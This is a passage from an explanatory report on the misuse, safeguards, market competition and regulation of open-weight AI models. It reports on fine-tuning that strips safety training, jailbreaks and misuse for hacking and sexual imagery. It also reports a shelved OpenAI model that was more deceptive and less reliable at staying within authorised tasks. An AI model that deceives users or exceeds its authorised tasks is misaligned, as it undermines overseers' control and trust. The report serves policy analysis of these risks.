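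But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding another safeguard after training prevented this, but no combination they tested withstood both further training and supplied documents. They argue that this weakness matters less than it seems, because a person who can find the right documents may not need the model much. Casper and colleagues are less sure, since human experts search for information more effectively than novices, and a model that knows the subject might also search more effectively than one that doesn't.

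O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is not many. An attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think getting good training material may be the real obstacle, because the fairly harmless dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. Nobody yet knows how much dangerous material an attacker would need.

OpenAI's results from filtering were less encouraging. It removed hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved some of the biology data, but the model did about as well in biology as a similar model trained without that reduction. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of the filtering probably matter, but they can't compare the cases closely because developers rarely disclose how much they removed.

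Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved problems in their review. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for simpler tendencies such as producing abuse, and it may not work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Researchers don't know whether it works as well in larger models or across many languages. They also lack standard tests that cover all the ways people might modify a model, so a safeguard can look strong against one kind of modification and fail against another. It is also unclear whether developers can build in enough resistance to create a meaningful barrier. Casper and colleagues add that private companies have limited incentives to work on these problems. Competition doesn't add much incentive, because few customers would choose a model for being hard to misuse.

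### A laboratory trial with novices

Most tests of biological risk measure what a model knows, which may differ greatly from what a person can do with its help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested what people can do. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

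Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and generally got further through each procedure. Hong and colleagues pooled the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

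So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They conclude that AI models of mid-2025 gave novices at most modest help, and warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Experts might get more out of the same models, and newer models make fewer mistakes.

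Participants with AI used closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. The trial therefore did not test open release, but its conditions were close to what someone with an unprotected downloaded model would have. The result gives some reassurance about open-weight models of similar ability, but much less about those of late 2026. None of these studies measured the lag between closed and open-weight models in biology. If it resembles the lag in hacking, models better than those in the trial have been available to download for some time.

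### Sexual images

The best-recorded harm is the one Kapoor and colleagues worked through as an example. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford counted nearly 35,000 image-generator variants on public sharing sites that were made to depict particular people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the variants depicted women. The people depicted ranged from celebrities to women with small followings on social media. Many of the variants were openly intended for making sexual images, though a download doesn't prove that someone made one.

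The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, reported in October 2023 that users of a single dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and judged nearly 3,000 illegal under British law. The charity said offenders could download everything they needed and work offline with no chance of detection. It confirmed 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. These counts cover all AI tools, so they don't show what share came from open-weight models. But Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making such material.

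The developers of these generators say little about preventing misuse. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documents for six image and video models that researchers had linked to deepfakes. The documents for only two models mentioned removing unsafe material from the training data, in no more than three sentences each, and none mentioned any of the other four safeguards in the review.

Kapoor and colleagues identified acting against the tailored versions as a feasible defence, but it has worked only in part. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai, the site that hosted most of the tailored versions in the Oxford study, banned models made to depict real people. This was a market sanction, but it did not come from rival AI developers. Within two months, the news site 404 Media found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

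Closed models can produce the same harm on a large scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that xAI's closed model Grok generated roughly three million sexualised images over about eleven days from late December 2025, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Keeping the weights private did not prevent this, but it did allow xAI to restrict the feature for everyone in January, after a public outcry. Nobody can restrict the image generators already on people's computers in this way.

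### Hacking

There are far fewer confirmed cases of hacking with open-weight models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware that had been emailed to officials. The malware used Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands, then ran them to collect documents. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. The attackers used a copy of the model hosted by Hugging Face instead of downloading it, which is partly why investigators could identify it.

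A month earlier, the security company Cato Networks had examined two chatbots that criminals were selling under the name WormGPT. One was based on Mistral's open-weight Mixtral and the other on Grok, which its seller accessed through xAI's paid service. The findings show that criminals sell tools based on both open-weight models and models accessed through a paid service, but not what customers did with those tools.

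In early 2026 a Russian-speaking criminal used AI to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries, according to Amazon. A security researcher who found one of the criminal's servers exposed on the internet reported that the attacker used both DeepSeek and Claude. DeepSeek is an open-weight model, but the attacker may have used it through an online service. The firewalls had weak passwords and no second login step, and a skilled attacker could have broken into them without AI.

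Demonstrations are easily mistaken for real attacks. In August 2025, three weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which ran the smaller gpt-oss model on a local machine. The program turned out to be an experiment by researchers at New York University, and nobody had used it in an attack. It showed that such malware was possible, and the tests of GLM-5.3 showed the same for more complex attacks, but neither counts as recorded harm.

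The most serious documented cases of 2025 involved a closed model. Anthropic reported in August that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment. In November it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 targets and had broken into a few. Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases. Attackers may have preferred Claude because it was more capable than the open-weight models of the time. But these cases are also easier to document than misuse of open-weight models, because Anthropic had records of its customers' requests.

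### Why misuse of downloaded models is undercounted

A company that runs a closed model can search its logs for crimes and publish what it finds, but nobody has such logs for a model on a private computer. The victim of a data theft or a fake image usually can't tell which model was used, if any. Even Hugging Face couldn't tell whose models had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. Companies that host open-weight models could publish figures on abuse by their customers, but those figures would leave out everyone who runs a model privately.

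In the confirmed cases of hacking with open-weight models, investigators could name the model because the attackers had used an online service, sold a product, or left a server exposed. A careful criminal with a downloaded copy would do none of these things, so counts of known incidents make open-weight models look safer, compared with closed ones, than they are. The size of this bias is unknown, and the number of hidden cases isn't necessarily enormous. Companies that run closed models also miss misuse. Kapoor and colleagues observe that a request to find vulnerabilities looks much the same whether it comes from a criminal or from someone trying to fix them.

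Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that the world had not yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. Undercounting can't explain this, because people would notice a catastrophe even if they couldn't identify the model used. But the absence of a catastrophe is evidence about the models available then, and much weaker evidence about the more capable ones released since.

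## Whether competition has made companies safer

Nobody can directly measure how competition affects AI safety, because there is no otherwise identical AI industry with a single developer to compare with today's. Economists have made this kind of comparison in older industries, where some firms have a nearby competitor and others don't. Their results suggest when competition is likely to make AI companies more careful and when it isn't.

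### Garages and rating agencies

In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much to stay on the road. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests by 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't attract customers by charging less, but they can be lenient. For example, a mechanic can erase the fault codes from a car's computer just before testing it. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year, and those who left also took their repairs elsewhere.

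Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point in most versions of the analysis. Because only 7% of cars failed, one more nearby competitor led garages to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The effect is small, but three results suggest that competition caused it. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, weren't more lenient when other garages were nearby. The effect was larger for cars whose records were easier to manipulate. And newly opened garages, which had few regular customers, responded more to competition than established ones did.

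*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may inspect vehicles in each area. The study covers 13 areas where the government added a competitor, and more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. After a competitor arrived, the pass rate for the emissions test at existing stations rose from 90% to about 95%, so those stations rejected about half as many polluting cars. Air pollution in those areas rose by about 20%. Most of the change came when a monopoly gained its first rival, and later rivals made little difference. This would explain the small effect in New York, where most garages already had plenty of competition.

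Chilean stations also became more lenient when checking brakes and other safety equipment, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in accidents. They suggest that drivers may learn about the faults anyway, then repair them or drive more carefully. Drivers have good reason to do so because bad brakes endanger them, whereas other people breathe most of their exhaust. This explanation is uncertain because accidents also have many other causes.

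Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay, have a similar conflict of interest because the borrower usually pays for the rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in a typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used differences in Fitch's growth across industries to study how the two older agencies responded.

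Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger share. In one of the main comparisons, a typical difference in competition was enough to move about one company in five up a step on the rating scale. The ratings also became less useful as warnings. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high. Accounting figures predicted defaults equally well in both cases, so the companies hadn't simply become harder to judge.

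Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits a rating agency could expect from a good reputation, as Klein and Leffler's model predicts. Reputation is also a slow check on ratings, because defaults are rare and may come many years after the rating. They contrast this with research that found competition had good effects among stock analysts. Investors indirectly pay those analysts, whose short-term predictions soon prove right or wrong.

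The credit-rating result is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined Fitch's growth and found no link with inflated ratings once they allowed for hidden differences between industries. But a later study of Japan, summarised by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2023), supports Becker and Milbourn's result. It found that S&P gave Japanese companies higher ratings after a local competitor won recognition from American regulators and weakened S&P's position.

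Garages and rating agencies are paid inspectors, so the closest parallel in AI is an outside auditor chosen by the developer. Auditors who had to compete for developers' business would have the same reason to be lenient. AI developers are also partly in this position, because they test their own models, decide whether the results are good enough, and sell to customers who may find safeguards a nuisance.

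### When competition saved patients

English hospitals provide the best evidence that competition can make a service safer. Before 2006, doctors generally sent patients to a local hospital. The National Health Service then told family doctors to offer patients a choice of at least five hospitals, along with information about them, while paying hospitals a fixed amount for each diagnosis. In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) compared hospitals with many nearby competitors to those with few. *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (American Economic Association, 2016) reports that heart attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least. Patients moved towards hospitals with shorter waits and fewer infections, and hospitals with more competition didn't spend more.

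An earlier experiment with competition had a different result. In the 1990s, local health authorities and some family doctors bought care for patients, and hospitals competed for their contracts partly on price. Propper, Burgess and Green (2000), in *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?*, found slightly higher death rates from heart attacks in areas with more competition, after accounting for differences between patients. The government didn't publish hospitals' death rates until 1999, so buyers could compare prices far more easily than quality. In the version published in 2004, Propper and colleagues attributed the result to buyers' limited information about quality. They compared different hospitals over the same period, so some of the gap may reflect differences they couldn't measure.

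Fixed prices alone don't explain why the later reform worked better, since New York fixed the price of emissions tests too. Nor did fixed prices protect all hospital patients. *Hospital competition and quality for non‐emergency patients in the English NHS* (Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani, 2021) reports that public hospitals with more competitors reduced the quality of hip and knee replacements after the reform and made patients wait longer. The likely reason is that hospitals lost money on these operations at the fixed price, so they had little to gain from attracting more patients.

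| Market | Who chose the supplier | What they could see | Who bore the harm | What more rivalry went with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle inspections | Car owners | Whether the car passed | Mainly other people | More lenient tests |
| Credit ratings | Borrowers, who paid | The rating they received | Investors | Higher, less accurate ratings, though this is disputed |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Health authorities and family doctors | Prices, but little about quality | Patients | Slightly more deaths |
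| English hospitals after 2006 | Patients, with their doctors | Waiting times and some measures of quality | Patients | Fewer deaths, but worse hip and knee surgery |

Competition seems to help when the people choosing a supplier can see its quality and would suffer from poor quality themselves, and when the supplier gains from attracting them. These conditions hold for some AI failures. A business will soon notice if a model gives wrong answers or deletes its files, and it can switch suppliers. It is much less likely to know whether the model would help a stranger make a biological weapon, and most of the victims would not be customers.

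### Safety promises that depend on rivals

The two leading American developers have said that their competitors' behaviour affects their own safety rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs before release. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI said that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

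OpenAI attached four conditions to this. It would have to first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit that it was making an adjustment, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than its competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

The clause only permits OpenAI to lower its safeguards, so it doesn't show that competition has weakened any particular one. The conditions make it harder to lower them secretly or suddenly. But OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions, and the last condition is weak if the competitor has almost no safeguards. If every leading company adopted the same clause, a single careless release could allow all of them to lower their standards, as long as each stayed slightly stricter than the careless company.

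Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to pause development from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a dangerous level of ability before the company had adequate safeguards. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious list of what it thinks the whole industry should do, and doesn't commit to following the second list unilaterally.

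Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests often couldn't establish whether a model had reached a dangerous level. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't confidently say they were safe, but the results didn't prove they were dangerous. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company would find it very hard to meet the strictest requirements, such as protecting weights from the most capable state hackers, without help from governments and other companies.

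Competition was also part of Anthropic's explanation. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The current version of the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome.

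This is close to Bostrom's reasoning that a small lead leaves no time for caution. It is also a convenient argument for a company that wants to keep selling its products, and any of its competitors could use it. Anthropic wrote in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation of competitive pressure, before a competitor had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

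Anthropic kept some commitments that don't depend on competitors. It promises to maintain its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, including filters on what users ask and what the model answers. It also publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. Other commitments apply only if Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Competition can support safety under this arrangement only if someone verifies what every company is doing.

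Anthropic also claims that competition has improved safety. It had hoped that its 2023 policy would start a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Some companies also introduced filters like Anthropic's for biological weapons. But governments were also pressing companies for safety policies. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish theirs. OpenAI published its framework the following month. Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, days before a summit in Seoul where 16 companies promised to have one. Anthropic may well have provided the model for these policies, but the effect of its example can't be separated from the effect of political pressure.

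Regulation has since taken over part of this role. California, New York and the European Union now require, or are starting to require, leading developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. In May, OpenAI (2026) released a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. Companies must meet their legal duties whatever their competitors do, although those duties may require less than the companies once promised voluntarily.

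### A cancelled release

OpenAI has also held back a model despite strong competition. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that the company had shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive than earlier models and less reliable at staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

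This is a real case of prevention, which OpenAI attributes to an internal standard. Competition gave the company a short-term reason to release the model anyway, so its decision not to is evidence against the simplest version of the racing argument, in which a company with close rivals takes hardly any precautions. However, the delay was short and OpenAI had another model on the way, so it gave up much less than it would have by pausing development.

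Competition may still have contributed to the decision. Customers who let a model work on their files and accounts will quickly notice if it deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and they could switch to Claude or Gemini. They might not have noticed as quickly if the model had only become better at advising poisoners. Legal pressure is another possible cause, because several American states were already investigating OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI has published nothing that shows how much weight it gave to either. The reason for Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 is similarly unclear, since the delay both reduced a risk and advertised how capable the model was.

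### Rivals testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct form of oversight in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They published the results in August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The companies relaxed some of the safeguards on their services so the tests would reveal more about the models themselves.

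Each company found weaknesses in the other's models that customers would want to know about. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, including requests for help with drugs and biological weapons. OpenAI's o3 did better, matching or beating Claude on many of the tests. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more but made more mistakes.

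Competitors make useful testers because they have skilled staff, their own tests, and something to gain from finding problems. They may also exaggerate what they find, although in this case each company published results unflattering to its own models. But the exercise depended on both companies' cooperation. In late July, before the results came out, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, though it said it would still allow access for safety testing. A company that gives competitors access voluntarily can end it whenever the results become embarrassing.

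The tests also came too late to prevent anything, because the public could already use all the models. OpenAI said its newer GPT-5 had improved on several of the weaknesses, but it had released GPT-5 before the results came out. So the exercise allowed inspection and detected weaknesses, but it is hard to establish whether it helped correct them. Open weights remove the need for permission, so Anthropic could test GLM-5.3 without asking Z.ai, but they don't make the developer respond to the results.

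### The safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* suggests that leading developers differ in their safety practices, which they probably wouldn't if competition had the same effect on every company. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence on eight companies from public documents and a questionnaire. A panel of independent experts graded each company in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing.

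Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five (xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba) got grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that might become more capable than people. All eight compete for users, staff and investment, so competition hasn't raised the weaker companies to the standard of the stronger ones or lowered the stronger ones to the level of the weaker. Company policy and national circumstances evidently matter a good deal too.

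The three best-graded companies keep their strongest models closed, while four of the other five are known mainly for open-weight models. This pattern agrees with the transparency index, in which prominent open-weight developers disclosed little about risks. The pattern doesn't show that publishing weights makes a company careless. A company whose users run their own copies can only partly carry out some of the practices that earn credit, such as monitoring how people use a model. The three Chinese companies also operate under different laws and customs, and a panel that relies heavily on published documents may not fully account for them.

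The grades are judgments based mostly on what companies publish or tell the institute, so a company that keeps its careful procedures secret will score badly, and a company may score well for an impressive policy it doesn't follow. The institute campaigns for strict limits on the most powerful AI, although outside experts assign the grades. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each did slightly better than in the July 2025 edition, but the panel and the criteria had changed, so the small differences are weak evidence of whether the companies had become safer. Several editions with the same criteria would be better evidence of whether public comparison encourages improvement.

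### Whether customers choose on safety

Competition can punish unsafe companies only if customers consider safety when they choose. OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to hundreds of models through a single account, provides useful evidence because its users can switch models very easily. In late 2025 it published a study, written with Andreessen Horowitz, of more than 100 trillion tokens of use. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 1.2% of weekly use in late 2024 but nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, and averaged about 13% over the year.

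These users were willing to leave established suppliers, so the study supports the claim that open weights increase competition. But it contains little evidence that they left because of safety. More than half the use of open-weight models was for role-play, in which a model that refuses less may be more attractive. Some of the growth also came before September 2025, when CAISI reported how easily a DeepSeek model could be jailbroken, so that result couldn't have influenced those customers.

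OpenRouter's users are mostly software developers and enthusiasts, and its data leave out people who use a company's own app or run a downloaded model themselves. The data show which models people used but not why. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenRouter and signed the letter in favour of open weights, which is a reason to treat the interpretation of the data with some caution, though not necessarily the counts.

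Large companies seem to switch less often. In mid-2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed about 150 people who make technical decisions at businesses. Only 11% had changed their supplier of AI models in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Open models handled 13% of these businesses' AI work, down from 19% six months earlier. Menlo attributed buyers' choices mainly to performance. It is a major investor in Anthropic, whose success it highlighted in the survey.

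Andreessen Horowitz's 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers found that security and cost had become more important to buyers relative to accuracy. Business buyers usually take security to mean the protection of their own data and systems, rather than safety more broadly. Their demand for it gives developers a reason to stop outsiders from hijacking a model through instructions hidden in an email, since the customer would be the victim, but much less reason to prevent the model from helping someone attack a different company.

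The surveys and the OpenRouter data are from 2025, and customers may have become more concerned since the intrusions of 2026, but the findings fit the pattern in the older industries. Customers will probably press AI companies over failures that they notice and that harm them directly. Better public testing could widen that pressure, since a business that can't examine a model itself can still read a comparison before signing a contract. However, it would not discourage customers who want a model without safeguards.

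### Whether open weights spread power

The July 2026 letter argued more broadly that openness keeps a few companies from controlling AI. A business with its own copy of a model doesn't depend on a supplier that could raise its prices, withdraw the model or refuse a particular use. Smaller companies can build products without training a model from scratch, and developers of closed models have to compete with models anyone can download.

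There is evidence for each of these benefits. AISI found DeepSeek V4-Pro far cheaper to use than a closed model of similar hacking ability, and Hugging Face could turn to GLM-5.2 when closed services refused to help it investigate the July intrusion. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have used open releases to win users worldwide from much larger American companies.

*Open (For Business)*, a 2023 paper by David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, argues that open models do not by themselves make the AI industry less concentrated. The three developed it into an article for Nature the following year. They accept that open models can offer some transparency and let people reuse and adapt them, but argue that a model is only one of the things needed to build and run AI. A few companies control most of the computing power. Good training data is expensive to collect and often depends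 on large numbers of low-paid workers who label examples and correct models' answers. Even the free software that most developers use to build models came largely from Meta and Google.

They also argue that large companies can profit from openness. When outsiders build on a company's free model, they improve it, learn the company's tools and help make the model a standard, all without being paid by the company. Many of them then rent computing power from one of the big cloud companies. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both signed the letter, earn money this way whichever model a customer prefers. This doesn't make the letter's argument wrong, but it means that competition among models can flourish while the businesses that supply their computing power remain concentrated.

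The success of Chinese developers since 2023 weakens one part of this argument. Companies outside the small group of American giants have trained models close to the best and given them away. But they still needed a lot of money and computing power, and Alibaba, which develops Qwen, is itself a cloud giant. Most organisations that download a model can modify it but couldn't train its successor. They depend on a few developers to keep publishing, and those developers can stop, as Zuckerberg suggested Meta might.

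Open weights limit what a supplier can do to customers who already have a good enough model, because those customers can keep using it or pay another company to host it. They do much less to spread control over the next generation of models, which still belongs to whoever can pay to train them. A customer unhappy with a developer's safety practices can switch to another model but has no say in what that developer trains next.

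## How laws treat open models

Governments, unlike customers, can set conditions on what a developer releases. In at least some respects, the European Union, the United States and China all regulate developers who publish their models' weights more lightly than those who don't. The EU does so because publication already provides some of the information regulators want. The United States and China do so mostly for economic and strategic reasons.

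### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It exempts developers from some of these rules if they publish a model's weights, and information about its architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. They don't have to publish the training data, so a model that is only open-weight can qualify.

| Duty of the developer | Closed model | Openly licensed model | Any model with systemic risk |
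|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

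In the Act's preamble, legislators reasoned that open models are already highly transparent. They kept the two duties about copyright and training content because publishing weights doesn't necessarily reveal what data a model was trained on. The waiver is still generous, because the technical documentation it removes also covers how the developer trained and tested the model, which nobody can learn from the weights. The prominent open developers in the transparency index disclosed little about their data or their risk tests.

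The exemption applies only to models with a properly open licence. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a developer loses the exemption if it limits the model to research, or requires a separate licence once a product has a certain number of users. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), so those models may not qualify.

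The waiver does not cover models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will. Legislators considered early notice especially valuable for open models because safety measures may be harder to apply after release.

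The threshold is only a rough dividing line. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token. DeepSeek's published figures for the base model of R1 (37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens) imply that training it took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. R1 was close to the frontier in early 2025, but it would have kept the exemption unless the Commission designated it.

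### Who answers for a modified model

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become legally responsible as a provider, but only for the modification. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this normally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24.

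Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing power than the amount that would make someone a provider. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens needs about 6 × 10^18 operations, less than a 500,000th of that amount. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten harmful examples were enough to compromise a model's safety training, for less than $0.20. Computing power is therefore almost useless for measuring how much protection someone has removed, though it is a reasonable guide to how much new ability they have added.

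Other rules cover part of the gap. The AI Act's voluntary code of practice asks the original developers of systemic-risk models to test, before release, what a realistic misuser could get out of them. A company that builds a modified model into a hiring system, for instance, has to follow the rules for that kind of product. A new EU directive, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, can also make a company liable for defects in software it has substantially modified. Gomes expects this liability to give businesses a reason to be careful, but it will have little effect on someone who uploads an unprotected model anonymously.

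### The United States

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them for now. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* gives two main reasons. Nobody could reliably predict from the existing evidence what future models could do, and even with perfect predictions, the marginal risks and benefits would be extremely difficult to measure.

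NTIA wanted the government to watch for warning signs, such as new abilities in closed models, which open ones would probably match "within months or years". Public commenters estimated the delay at about six months to a year and a half, although Meta thought no general estimate was possible. AISI has since measured a shorter lag in hacking, so closed models give less advance warning than most commenters expected. Monitoring protects people only if the government can act on a warning before a developer publishes the weights.

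That December, a bipartisan House task force similarly wanted Congress to avoid undue burdens on developers "in the absence of clear, demonstrable risk", according to Axios' *House unveils bipartisan AI report* (2024).

The Trump administration went from tolerating open models to promoting them. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it left the choice between open and closed release to developers and told federal agencies to create a supportive environment for open models. It argued that startups could use such models without depending on one supplier, that businesses and agencies could keep sensitive data on their own machines, and that American open models might become a world standard. These arguments concern economics and influence and don't depend on outsiders finding flaws. The administration gave the government some of the work of finding flaws by asking CAISI to test advanced American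 and foreign models for security risks.

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026) told agencies to design a voluntary review of the models most capable of hacking. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test. The section on the review cannot be used to create mandatory licensing, and the order contains no exemption for open weights.

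Officials later wrote a framework under the order, and the exemption appears only in accounts of that framework. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three unnamed people who said the review would not apply to open-weight models. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026) reported that White House advisers had told companies on August 4 that the government would not test such models for now. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026), which relayed American reports, said the government might review them later if their abilities jumped. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

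The administration has given no official reason for the exemption. MacCarthy attributes it partly to a campaign by Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies to prevent restrictions on Chinese open models. Dahlkamp and colleagues observed that open models were not yet as capable as the best American ones. That reason for the exemption was stronger on August 4 than on August 14, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

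Closed developers have less freedom than the word "voluntary" suggests. In June, according to Gao, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. An order like the one to Anthropic could not withdraw a model that people had already downloaded, so the exemption covers the models for which review before release matters most.

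Congress has focused on where models come from. In November, the Republican chairs of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They compared it to the spread of Huawei's cheap telecoms equipment. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The chairs argued that a model may be harder to remove because people can rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They also cited public reports that an attacker had used a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks in the autumn.

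The chairs' 12 recommendations include building an American open-weight alternative, testing Chinese models systematically, and barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). A rule based only on nationality would miss unsafe American models. Companies would also list the AI components in their products, which would help them correct flaws in models from any country. Many users of Log4j never repaired it because they didn't know they had it. A separate bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones was advancing in September (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI*, 2026). Neither the chairs' report nor the bill had become law by early December.

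### China

China's government has promoted open models for much the same strategic reasons. According to the American committee chairs, its State Council directed the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The chairs see this as a plan to make other countries dependent.

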